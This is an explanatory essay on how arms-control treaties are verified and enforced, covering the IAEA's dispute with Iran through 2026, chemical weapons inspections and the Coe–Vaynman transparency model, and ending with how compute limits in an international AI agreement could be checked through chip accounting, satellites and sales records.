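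The IAEA's board approved a stricter version in 2005, and a state can adopt it by exchanging letters with the agency. That costs almost nothing, yet 15 states had not done it almost 20 years later, and 13 still had not by June 2025. In some of them, officials in a small ministry may not have made it a priority. But Saudi Arabia, which has enough officials, kept its old protocol until 2024 while planning nuclear power stations.

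### When obeying costs more than checking

Destroying weapons safely is often the largest cost. Kopte, Renner and Wilke (1996) estimated in *The Cost of Disarmament* that destroying chemical weapons costs up to ten times as much as making them. The United States then had about 31,400 tons to destroy. In the mid-1980s the army had expected the job to cost less than $2 billion. By the time it finished in July 2023, the total was around $40 billion, which is well over $1 million a ton and roughly 400 times the OPCW's current annual budget.

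The cost rose partly because people would no longer accept cheap disposal methods. Armies used to dump old chemical weapons at sea, and the US Navy planned to dump the hulls of its retired submarines there too until it found toxic chemicals in them in 1989. According to Kopte and colleagues, it then recycled them for $3.5–4.5 million each. But most of the $40 billion was not a cost of the convention, because Congress had ordered the destruction of the stockpile before the convention existed. The convention added inspectors and a deadline, which the United States missed by 11 years even after an extension.

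The imbalance is even greater for the US programme to maintain warheads without testing them. Its planned cost in the 1990s was $3.6–4.0 billion a year, between 45 and 67 times the forecast cost of monitoring a test ban worldwide. But the test-ban treaty does not require the programme. In 1995 President Clinton made it a condition of American support for a ban, to reassure people who doubted that warheads would stay reliable without tests. The programme is best seen as spending to win political support for giving up testing, and the United States has kept funding it although the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

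Export controls put most of their cost on companies. Krass guessed that they cost American companies $1–10 billion a year in lost sales, which is 20 to 200 times what the government spent on running them. The country loses less than the value of those sales, since the companies save the cost of making the goods and may sell something else. His guess also covers controls on much more than chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Provisions of the Export Administration Regulations* estimates that the convention's own export paperwork takes only 28 hours a year for 52 respondents.

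Congress monitors the damage to business. Each year the bureau must certify whether the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are significantly harming legitimate chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Impact of Chemical Weapons Convention Under Review*. The bureau first asks companies for evidence, which is a cheap way to learn about costs that don't appear in any budget.

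### Paying other states to comply

When a state wants to comply but can't afford to, other members may find it worthwhile to pay for it. The former Soviet Union was the clearest case. The Russian military estimated that carrying out START would cost the equivalent of about $6 billion in 1992 prices. Ukrainian officials put the cost of dismantling and handing over the nuclear weapons on their territory at $1.5–5 billion. Kopte and colleagues note that governments this short of money were tempted to store surplus weapons, let them decay or sell them abroad.

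In 1991 the US Congress set up a programme to help, known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. It paid for equipment and contractors to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines, and for better security at nuclear stores. At $400 million a year (Krass's mid-1990s figure for all such aid), the aid would have taken 15 years to cover Russia's START bill alone. But it could make a large difference to a particular job, and the Americans could usually see what they had bought, since it is easy to verify that a missile has been cut up.

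Some payments were closer to purchases. In 1994 the United States removed more than 1,320 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a metal plant in Kazakhstan. The transfer cost $7 million, and Kazakhstan received cash and help worth between $30 million and $100 million. Under a much bigger deal, the United States agreed to pay an estimated $11.9 billion over 20 years for 500 tons of uranium from Russian warheads, after it had been diluted into reactor fuel. Power companies wanted the fuel, so most of that money was not really aid. The deal was completed in 2013.

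American critics of Nunn-Lugar argued that it freed Russia to spend its own money on new weapons. That was probably true to some extent, although without the aid, Russia in the 1990s might have left the old weapons where they were. Ukraine's case shows a risk to the recipient. It had given up all its warheads by 1996 in return for aid, reactor fuel and promises to respect its borders, and it could not get the warheads back when Russia broke its promise in 2014.

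The Montreal Protocol has a permanent Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991. It collects money from richer members and pays developing countries the *agreed incremental cost* of complying, meaning the extra cost minus any savings. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on new equipment that saves it $200,000, the fund pays at most $800,000. The fund also pays for a small ozone office in most of these countries to collect data and file reports. Richer members pledged $965 million for 2024–2026.

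A fund like this has to avoid rewarding people for creating the problem. For each group of gases, the Multilateral Fund does not pay to convert factory capacity installed after a set date (July 1995 for CFCs), so nobody can build a plant after that date and profit from closing it. It also releases large grants in instalments as countries meet their targets. Even so, some foam makers in China went back to CFC-11 after 2012. The fund had already paid China to phase out CFCs, including the cost of changing equipment, but the banned gas was still cheaper to use.

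Payment therefore suits states whose main obstacle is money, especially when the result is easy to see. It would have had little effect on Iraq in the 1980s, because Iraq was spending heavily to get the weapons it wanted.

### Can't comply or won't comply

What help can achieve depends on why states break treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most violations are not deliberate. Governments choose which treaties to join and negotiate the terms, so they generally mean to keep them. When they fail, it is usually because the treaty's wording is unclear, they lack the officials or money, or they need more time. The Chayeses therefore considered sanctions mostly a waste of effort and thought members should clarify the rules, ask for explanations and offer help.

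Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and that members rarely punished anyone, but they thought this was because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's *depth* as the difference between what it requires and what a state would do without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement, so good compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence of what would happen under deep ones.

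Under the deterrence formula, if the chance of detection is 25%, a state has no incentive to cheat when the loss from getting caught is more than three times the gain. If a deeper treaty doubles what a state could gain by cheating, the penalty must also double or detection must improve, and training courses for officials don't do either.

The chemical declarations fit the Chayeses' account well, since Denmark had nothing to gain by filing late, on 16 April. The limit on large underground tests fits the opposing account. Washington and Moscow observed it for about 15 years without policing, and neither seems to have had much need for bigger explosions. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is harder for the Chayeses' account to explain, because the Soviet Union had plenty of officials and understood what the ban meant.

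The two sides largely describe different kinds of violation, and a treaty can face both. The Montreal Protocol required a lot of its members, and compliance was still high. It offered money and advice, as the Chayeses would recommend, but it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which is much closer to what Downs and his colleagues had in mind. The effects of the aid and the trade restrictions are hard to separate.

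Offering help first makes it easier to tell violations caused by a lack of capacity from deliberate ones. The IAEA trained more than 358 specialists from 147 states in the year to June 2025, and it runs a more intensive programme in Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. If a government still files nothing after others have drafted its forms and trained its staff, lack of capacity becomes a less convincing excuse.

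### Why a state may refuse inspection with nothing to hide

A government that has the money and officials to comply with a treaty, and intends to comply, may still refuse inspectors because of what else they might see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why treaties are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting the other side look everywhere. But inspectors with that much access would also learn how to attack the state.

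Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other watches it and can respond with force or by arming too. If both keep a deal, they save the cost of an arms race or a war. Call the value of that saving S. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Success is worth W more to the cheater than being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount for future periods, the deal deters cheating when

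[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λW − k

The left side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, since the deal ends if the effort succeeds or is detected. The right side is the expected gain from trying. Suppose S is 10, λ is 10% and k is 1. The watching state then needs to detect at least one in three failed efforts if W is 50, and at least two in three if W is 80. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*.

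The *security requirement* sets a maximum detection rate. The more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war, and past some point it would rather attack, or arm to exploit what it has learned, than keep the deal. If that point comes at a detection rate of 50%, a deal is possible in the first example and impossible in the second. If inspections revealed only violations, there would be no maximum. A deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal.

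The minimum also depends on what the treaty limits. Compliance with a total ban is easier to judge than compliance with a numerical limit. But Coe and Vaynman point out that one secret bomb matters far more to a country's rivals if everyone thinks the country has none than if it already has a hundred. A ban may therefore need closer monitoring than a limit.

The first of three periods used to test the argument is the years between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and the powers did not agree to any. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if the French saw the shortage, they would stop trusting Britain's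 promise of help against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan how weakly it defended the Philippines.

Iraq had suspended its secret weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, which persuaded many American officials that it was still hiding weapons. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

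Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, the United States could have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and proof of disarmament might not have satisfied people who also had other reasons for wanting him gone.

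The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring only at Votkinsk and Magna, and inspectors could use the sensor at Votkinsk to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the legal ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

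That last detail is a problem for the theory, because if a new leader can decide that the risk was never serious, the size of the risk is partly a matter of opinion. A researcher who judges it from what officials said at the time may be recording their excuses. Domestic politics could also matter. Vaynman herself argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can lead rivals to make agreements, some with light monitoring and others with intensive verification.

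Other scholars give different reasons for the shortage of treaties. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, stresses that governments also use negotiations to gain an advantage over a rival. Coe and Vaynman answer that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, blames hostile intentions, arguing that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider vital to their goals and that Washington is slow to act even when it knows they are cheating. In the model, good monitoring makes intentions irrelevant only because detection leads to punishment, so better monitoring achieves little if cheating goes unpunished.

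Coe and Vaynman also leave out the cost of inspections, which they call typically negligible beside the cost of arming or war. The record of the Cold War treaties supports them. Their larger omission is the cost of compliance. If a treaty obliges a state to spend billions on destroying weapons or keeping old ones reliable, the saving S shrinks, and monitoring has to be tighter to deter cheating.

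### Letting inspectors see only what they need

The usual compromise is *managed access*, a set of rules that lets inspectors check a site while the host hides what is unrelated to the treaty. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

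The host can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and a secret weapons project occupies five. Inspectors who pick ten have a 42% chance of entering at least one of the five while seeing only a tenth of the building. The chance is that high only if the host can't clear the rooms before they arrive, and the host gets some time to prepare. A small project may also fit into one room, which lowers the chance to 10%. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how well these rules work comes from exercises.

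The US Congress did not think managed access protected the country enough. The law it passed in 1998 to implement the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate had also insisted that no sample collected in the United States could leave the country. If other members of the convention claimed the same rights, inspectors could lose access to the sites that worried them most.

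When samples have to stay in the country, inspectors need to analyse them on the spot. The OPCW's inspectors carry an instrument that can limit what they learn. It separates a sample into its ingredients, then breaks up the molecules of each one and weighs the fragments, which produces a distinctive pattern. Software compares these patterns with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and, in its restricted mode, shows the inspectors only the matches. They can therefore check a plant for nerve agents without learning the recipe for its new pesticide.

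Inspectors still take samples only occasionally on routine visits. They did so in one of the three inspections of ordinary chemical plants in Britain in 2025. In restricted mode, the instrument also can't report a chemical that is missing from its library. The Soviet Union developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, that the convention's schedules did not list. Members added them only in 2019, after somebody had used one in the English city of Salisbury. A company guarding an AI model might accept a similar filter, but it would likewise miss any violation that the people writing its list had not anticipated.

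## Acting when compliance cannot be confirmed

Inspectors and analysts often find anomalies, such as a speck of uranium at an undeclared site. Many have innocent explanations, so treaty bodies usually go through several stages before anyone punishes a state, and somebody can block the process at each stage. The table lists the stages at the IAEA, with examples from its dispute with Iran, where the stages did not happen in the usual order.

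| Stage | Who decides | What can block it | Example from Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical query | IAEA staff | The state gives no answer, or a poor one | Questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites |
| Consultation | The director general and the state | Either side breaks off | Agreement on inspection procedures, September 2025 |
| Request for access | The director general, with the Board's backing if needed | The state refuses, or fighting makes a visit unsafe | Request to enter the Isfahan tunnels, February 2026 |
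| Formal finding | The Board, by majority vote | Too few votes | Finding of non-compliance, June 2025 |
| Referral | The Board, by majority vote | Too few votes, or a preference for waiting | Report to the Security Council, September 2026 |
| Response | The Security Council, or governments acting alone | A veto in the Council | Russia and China object to Council action |

The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material. It only has to find that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. This puts the burden on the suspected state, but the Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help and recommend that the General Conference suspend a member's privileges, but it has to leave anything stronger to the UN Security Council.

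The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Such a decision needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The General Assembly must debate each veto within ten working days but cannot override it, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The commissions set up by the treaties between Washington and Moscow can act only when both sides agree. A side that remains dissatisfied can only accept the problem or leave the treaty.

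### Three disputes between Washington and Moscow

In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's commission in 1983. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, but later conceded that it would do this badly. In 1987 they let three members of Congress visit the site. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989, after American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might otherwise reject START.

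Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value, but they describe a missile from the 2000s that might have mattered a good deal. START barred both sides from putting more warheads on an existing type of missile. Russia did so anyway and called the result a new type, the RS-24, which let it deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to object, and the commission agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart.

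The dispute that ended the INF Treaty in 2019 was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States first raised the issue with Russia in 2013, but the treaty's commission did not discuss the technical details until late 2016. Washington publicly named the missile only in late 2017 and explained the alleged violation a year later. It believed Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range from a fixed launcher and then deployed it on a mobile one. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so there was no agreed way to check.

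In these three cases the outcome depended little on how dangerous the violation was. Gorbachev wanted further treaties and gave up a radar of little military value. In the 2000s neither government wanted a quarrel over the RS-24, and by 2018 neither was willing to do much to save the INF Treaty. Earlier disclosure might have helped, but Podvig and Woolf suspect that Russia already had doubts about the treaty.

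### Undeclared sites in Iraq and refused access in North Korea

Before 1991 the IAEA had few doubts about Iraq. Its inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The agency had the right to request a special inspection of undeclared places, but it had little information on which to base a request. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. Within months they uncovered the secret programme, and in July 1991 the agency's Board found Iraq in non-compliance.

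The IAEA quickly found grounds to suspect North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of two waste sites that might have shown how much plutonium the country had. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

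The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but the Council only urged it to comply. The United States then negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's known plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of reactors. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

More spending on satellite pictures and analysts might have exposed Iraq's programme sooner, but it would not have overcome North Korea's refusal.

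### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors had detected uranium traces at several undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

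On the day of the finding, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

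In September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). Meanwhile Britain, France and Germany had brought back earlier UN sanctions using the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" clause, which Russia and China could not veto. On 20 November the Board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Its foreign minister blamed the Board's resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already declared the agreement void.

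According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency told Iran in early February 2026 that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the tunnels, and Iran did not agree. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all field verification there.

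Inspectors returned on 1 June 2026, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station. By then the IAEA had not verified 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% for almost a year, although it aims to check such material every month. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Before the attacks, the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of the stock.

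The IAEA could also no longer monitor ten undamaged facilities besides the three reactor units listed at Bushehr, so bomb damage was only part of the problem. Later in June, after the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, the agency's director general said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but they did not resume at the bombed sites.

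On 9 September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. The agency's Statute had required this step since the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. The four governments that proposed the referral said in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the Board had waited to give Iran more chances to cooperate.

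After the referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time because Russia and China oppose action. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American proposal to let UN experts keep monitoring the sanctions on Iran. The sanctions remain in force, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026), though Russia considers their return illegal.

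When the agency next reported, on 13 November, its inspectors had returned only to Bushehr, in September. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it still did not know exactly where the fourth enrichment plant was or whether the plant held nuclear material. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of facilities under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

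Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. This is a serious argument, because two countries had already bombed those facilities and an accurate report of where the uranium is could help them do it again. But Iran would have the same reason to keep quiet if it were diverting the uranium, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it is. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

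### What money could and couldn't have fixed

The IAEA said it was ready to return to Iran at short notice, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the Western powers as saying that no technical obstacle remained. The visits would also have been cheap. Monthly checks of the seven bombed facilities that had held nuclear material would have taken 119 visits from June 2025 to November 2026. At the agency's average of €57,000 per field activity, they would have cost about €6.8 million, or 4% of one year's verification budget.

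Money could have bought more satellite pictures of the tunnel entrance. At $3,000 each, daily pictures would cost about $1.1 million a year and would show when trucks came and went, but not what they carried. Money may also buy information from people inside a programme, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's. Iran cited the offer when it told the IAEA it was worried about confidentiality, so paying informants may make access harder to negotiate.

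No increase in the inspection budget could have made Iran admit inspectors. Sanctions relief helped persuade it to do so in 2015, but would not remove the threat of bombing. Money will matter again if Iran does let inspectors in, because an agency short of cash would suddenly have to measure tonnes of uranium and examine damaged buildings.

### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection is very hard to block because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour.

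Yet no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, although the United States has accused Russia, Iran and Myanmar of breaking it. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not ask for inspections in Russia. In Syria, the OPCW investigated chemical attacks outside the challenge-inspection process.

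A state may hesitate to request a challenge inspection because the inspectors may find nothing even when the accusation is true. The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to clear out a small laboratory. The accuser would then have helped the violator appear innocent. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider charging the accuser for the inspection. The accused state can also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser, which worries any government with secrets at its defence laboratories.

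A large part of the difficulty in demanding an inspection seems to be that it implies an accusation. American and Russian teams made short-notice visits for decades under INF, START and New START. Each side had a yearly quota and did not have to explain why it had chosen a base, so a visit prompted by suspicion looked the same as any other. But those visits were confined to declared sites, and states would find it harder to accept a quota of unexplained visits to undeclared ones.

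Challenge inspections may still deter some cheating, since a government can't be sure that nobody will request one. The IAEA has rarely used its special inspections either. North Korea refused the one the agency requested in 1993, and the only one the agency carried out, in Romania in 1992, was at Romania's invitation.

### False alarms and secret evidence

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose two of 100 sites are in violation, and a check catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it will flag 1.8 guilty sites and 4.9 innocent ones, so only 27% of the alarms are genuine. If a second, independent check of the flagged sites is equally accurate, 87% of the remaining alarms are genuine. This is a good reason to begin with queries and consultations. But the second check also clears some guilty sites, which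 lowers the share of violations caught from 90% to 81%, and it gives a violator more time.

Investigating a false alarm can be expensive. In 1998 American intelligence analysts suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. An American team visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. By then the United States had promised roughly 600,000 tons of food aid, which officials said was not payment for the visit.

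A government with real evidence of a violation may have to reveal how it got that evidence. A sharp photograph shows what its satellites can do, and details from a meeting may identify the person who leaked them. In 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its Board satellite photographs suggesting that North Korea had disguised a waste site, which helped persuade members to back the agency's request for access. In the case of Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States protected its sources, and other governments had to take its word. Commercial satellites reduce this problem because anybody can buy their pictures, so the IAEA could tell Iran exactly what it had seen at the Isfahan tunnels.

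### Suspending or leaving a treaty

New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause for suspension. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation anyway, citing American support for Ukraine, and promised to stay within the limits on warheads. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. When Russia stopped sharing data, the United States withheld its own data and missile notices and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

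Suspension appeals to a government that wants to end inspections, because it can still say it is keeping the treaty. Other members must either put up with this or give up the treaty. The American response put some pressure on Russia but didn't restore any of the information Washington had lost.

Withdrawal at least gives a warning. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea's announcement in 1993 that it would withdraw led to urgent negotiations. North Korea suspended that withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

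### Is verification wasted without enforcement?

In his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting a violation would not deter a government that expected to escape the consequences, and that democracies might find reasons not to respond. The record since then gives him considerable support. North Korea built its bombs after the IAEA had caught it in a false declaration, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed facilities despite repeated resolutions.

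The deterrence formula shows how much weak enforcement matters. Let q be the chance that other states punish a violation once they have detected it. Cheating then doesn't pay when

p > G / (G + qL)

Suppose a violator would lose nine times as much from punishment as it could gain from the violation. If every detected violation would be punished, six visits costing $360,000 in total are enough to deter it in the 100-site example. If other states would punish only one detected violation in five, inspectors need a 36% chance of detection, which takes 20 visits and $1.2 million. At one in 20, they need a 69% chance, which takes 45 visits and $2.7 million. Doubtful enforcement therefore makes deterrence more expensive, but inspections stop deterring altogether only when the chance that a detected violation will be punished is close to zero.

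Besides deterring violations, verification can give states time to respond to them. Podvig and Woolf point out that Washington and Moscow designed their treaties so that each side could survive a large violation and still have time to respond. Such a treaty doesn't need an outside body to punish violators, because the other side can restore the balance by building more weapons. In North Korea's case, 13 years passed between the request for access and the first bomb test. Other governments failed to stop the programme but had time to negotiate an eight-year freeze. Warning is much less useful if a violator can do serious harm within days, or if nobody has a useful response ready.

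The other benefit is legitimacy, because an inspectorate's finding can persuade more governments to join sanctions. Russia and China voted for UN sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, but the same kind of finding did not persuade them in 2026. Inspectors' findings can also weaken the accuser's case. Early in 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States failed to win the Security Council's support for an invasion. It still invaded, but with fewer allies than it wanted.

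Using force can also cut off the information that enforcement depends on. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the IAEA's checks on the uranium, and by November 2026 the agency could not say how much Iran still had or where it was.

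## What an AI agreement could check, and by what means

An agreement on AI might limit the computing power used to train a model, make owners register their AI chips, require safety tests before a model goes into service, or ban certain uses. Inspectors can't check rules this broad directly, so they need narrower claims that evidence can support or contradict, such as "no chip has left this building since March". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers, looks at how to turn policy goals into such claims before discussing ways to check them.

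| Possible rule | What a state would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared training above a set size | Its chips have too little unexplained time for such a run | Every chip counts, including unregistered ones |
| Registration of AI chips | Each registered chip is where the register puts it, and none is missing from the register | Smuggled and secretly made chips |
| Safety tests before use | The model in service is the one that passed | The tests may miss dangerous abilities |
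| Limits on use | Approved models do no forbidden work | Checking could expose customers' data |

The parties to an AI agreement have to decide early which claims they want to check, because some verification tools can check only one. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by Amodo, which develops such tools, asks governments and companies which claims matter most to them. Its examples include the claim that the model running on certain chips has passed particular tests.

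### Accounting for chip time

*Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI systems. A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which an agreement's rules would apply. Engineers count compute in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and the total for a training run is

C = N × s × u × t

where N is the number of chips, s is each chip's top speed, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ takes 2,900. Newer chips are several times faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.

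Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues add that training and running AI require computing hardware, and that specialised chips are far better at both than ordinary ones.

To show that it has not carried out a forbidden run, a state has to account for nearly all of its chips' time. Suppose it has a million H100s, which provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 69 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total. If 1% of the year's chip-hours are unaccounted for, inspectors can't rule out such a run.

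That is a demanding standard. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the chip-hours each job uses and let auditors check the logs. They think strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose of measuring how a company divides its compute. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute used to improve the company's models from 66% to 20%, and a 6% error would not hide that difference. But 6% of the chip-hours in the country with a million chips is enough for seven runs of 10²⁶ operations. Limits on single runs therefore require much more accurate accounting than limits on how companies divide their compute.

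### The methods and the access they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training or secret data centres and sorts them by the access they need. Some work with little or no help from the suspected state. Others need its permission, and the rest depend on special rules for advanced hardware.

| Method | Who does most of the work | Readiness |
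|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | The observing state | Usable now |
| Customs and sales records | Chip makers, dealers and customs officers | Partly in place for export controls |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees, at some personal risk | Usable now, if the law protects them |
| Chip counts and cameras | Inspectors and the host state | Usable now |
| Limits on connections between chips | Data-centre operators | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
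| Location checks built into chips | Chip makers | Several years |
| Separate verification hardware and a trusted data centre | Both sides | Months to several years of development |

### Satellites and power use

The buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations of a large AI data centre are visible from space, and its power use may show up in grid records or as heat. An H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s would need about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period would need only 4 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from the demand of a factory or hospital.

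Satellites also can't show what the chips are doing. According to Harack and colleagues, states can learn broadly what another state is doing this way, such as its investment in compute and power, but not the details of its computations. Outside observation is most useful for checking whether a declaration is complete, because a state would have to explain why a big data centre was missing from its list.

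A violator might also avoid big sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at *distributed training*, which spreads one run across several sites. They also recommend it because only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors have fewer places to watch.

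### Sales records

A chip register could work much like the missile notices under New START. Each chip would receive an identifier at the factory, and its owner would report every sale or move. Inspectors could check the totals independently against customs records, chip makers' accounts and the supply of specialised memory. If a factory shipped 100,000 chips and the owners had registered 97,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 3,000.

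The gaps are large, though. Nobody kept such a register for the chips already in use, and a state might make chips that it doesn't declare. Smuggling can also happen on a large scale, and Fortune has reported on a $2.5 billion scandal over smuggling to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that sum would buy about 60,000 chips, twice as many as the 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

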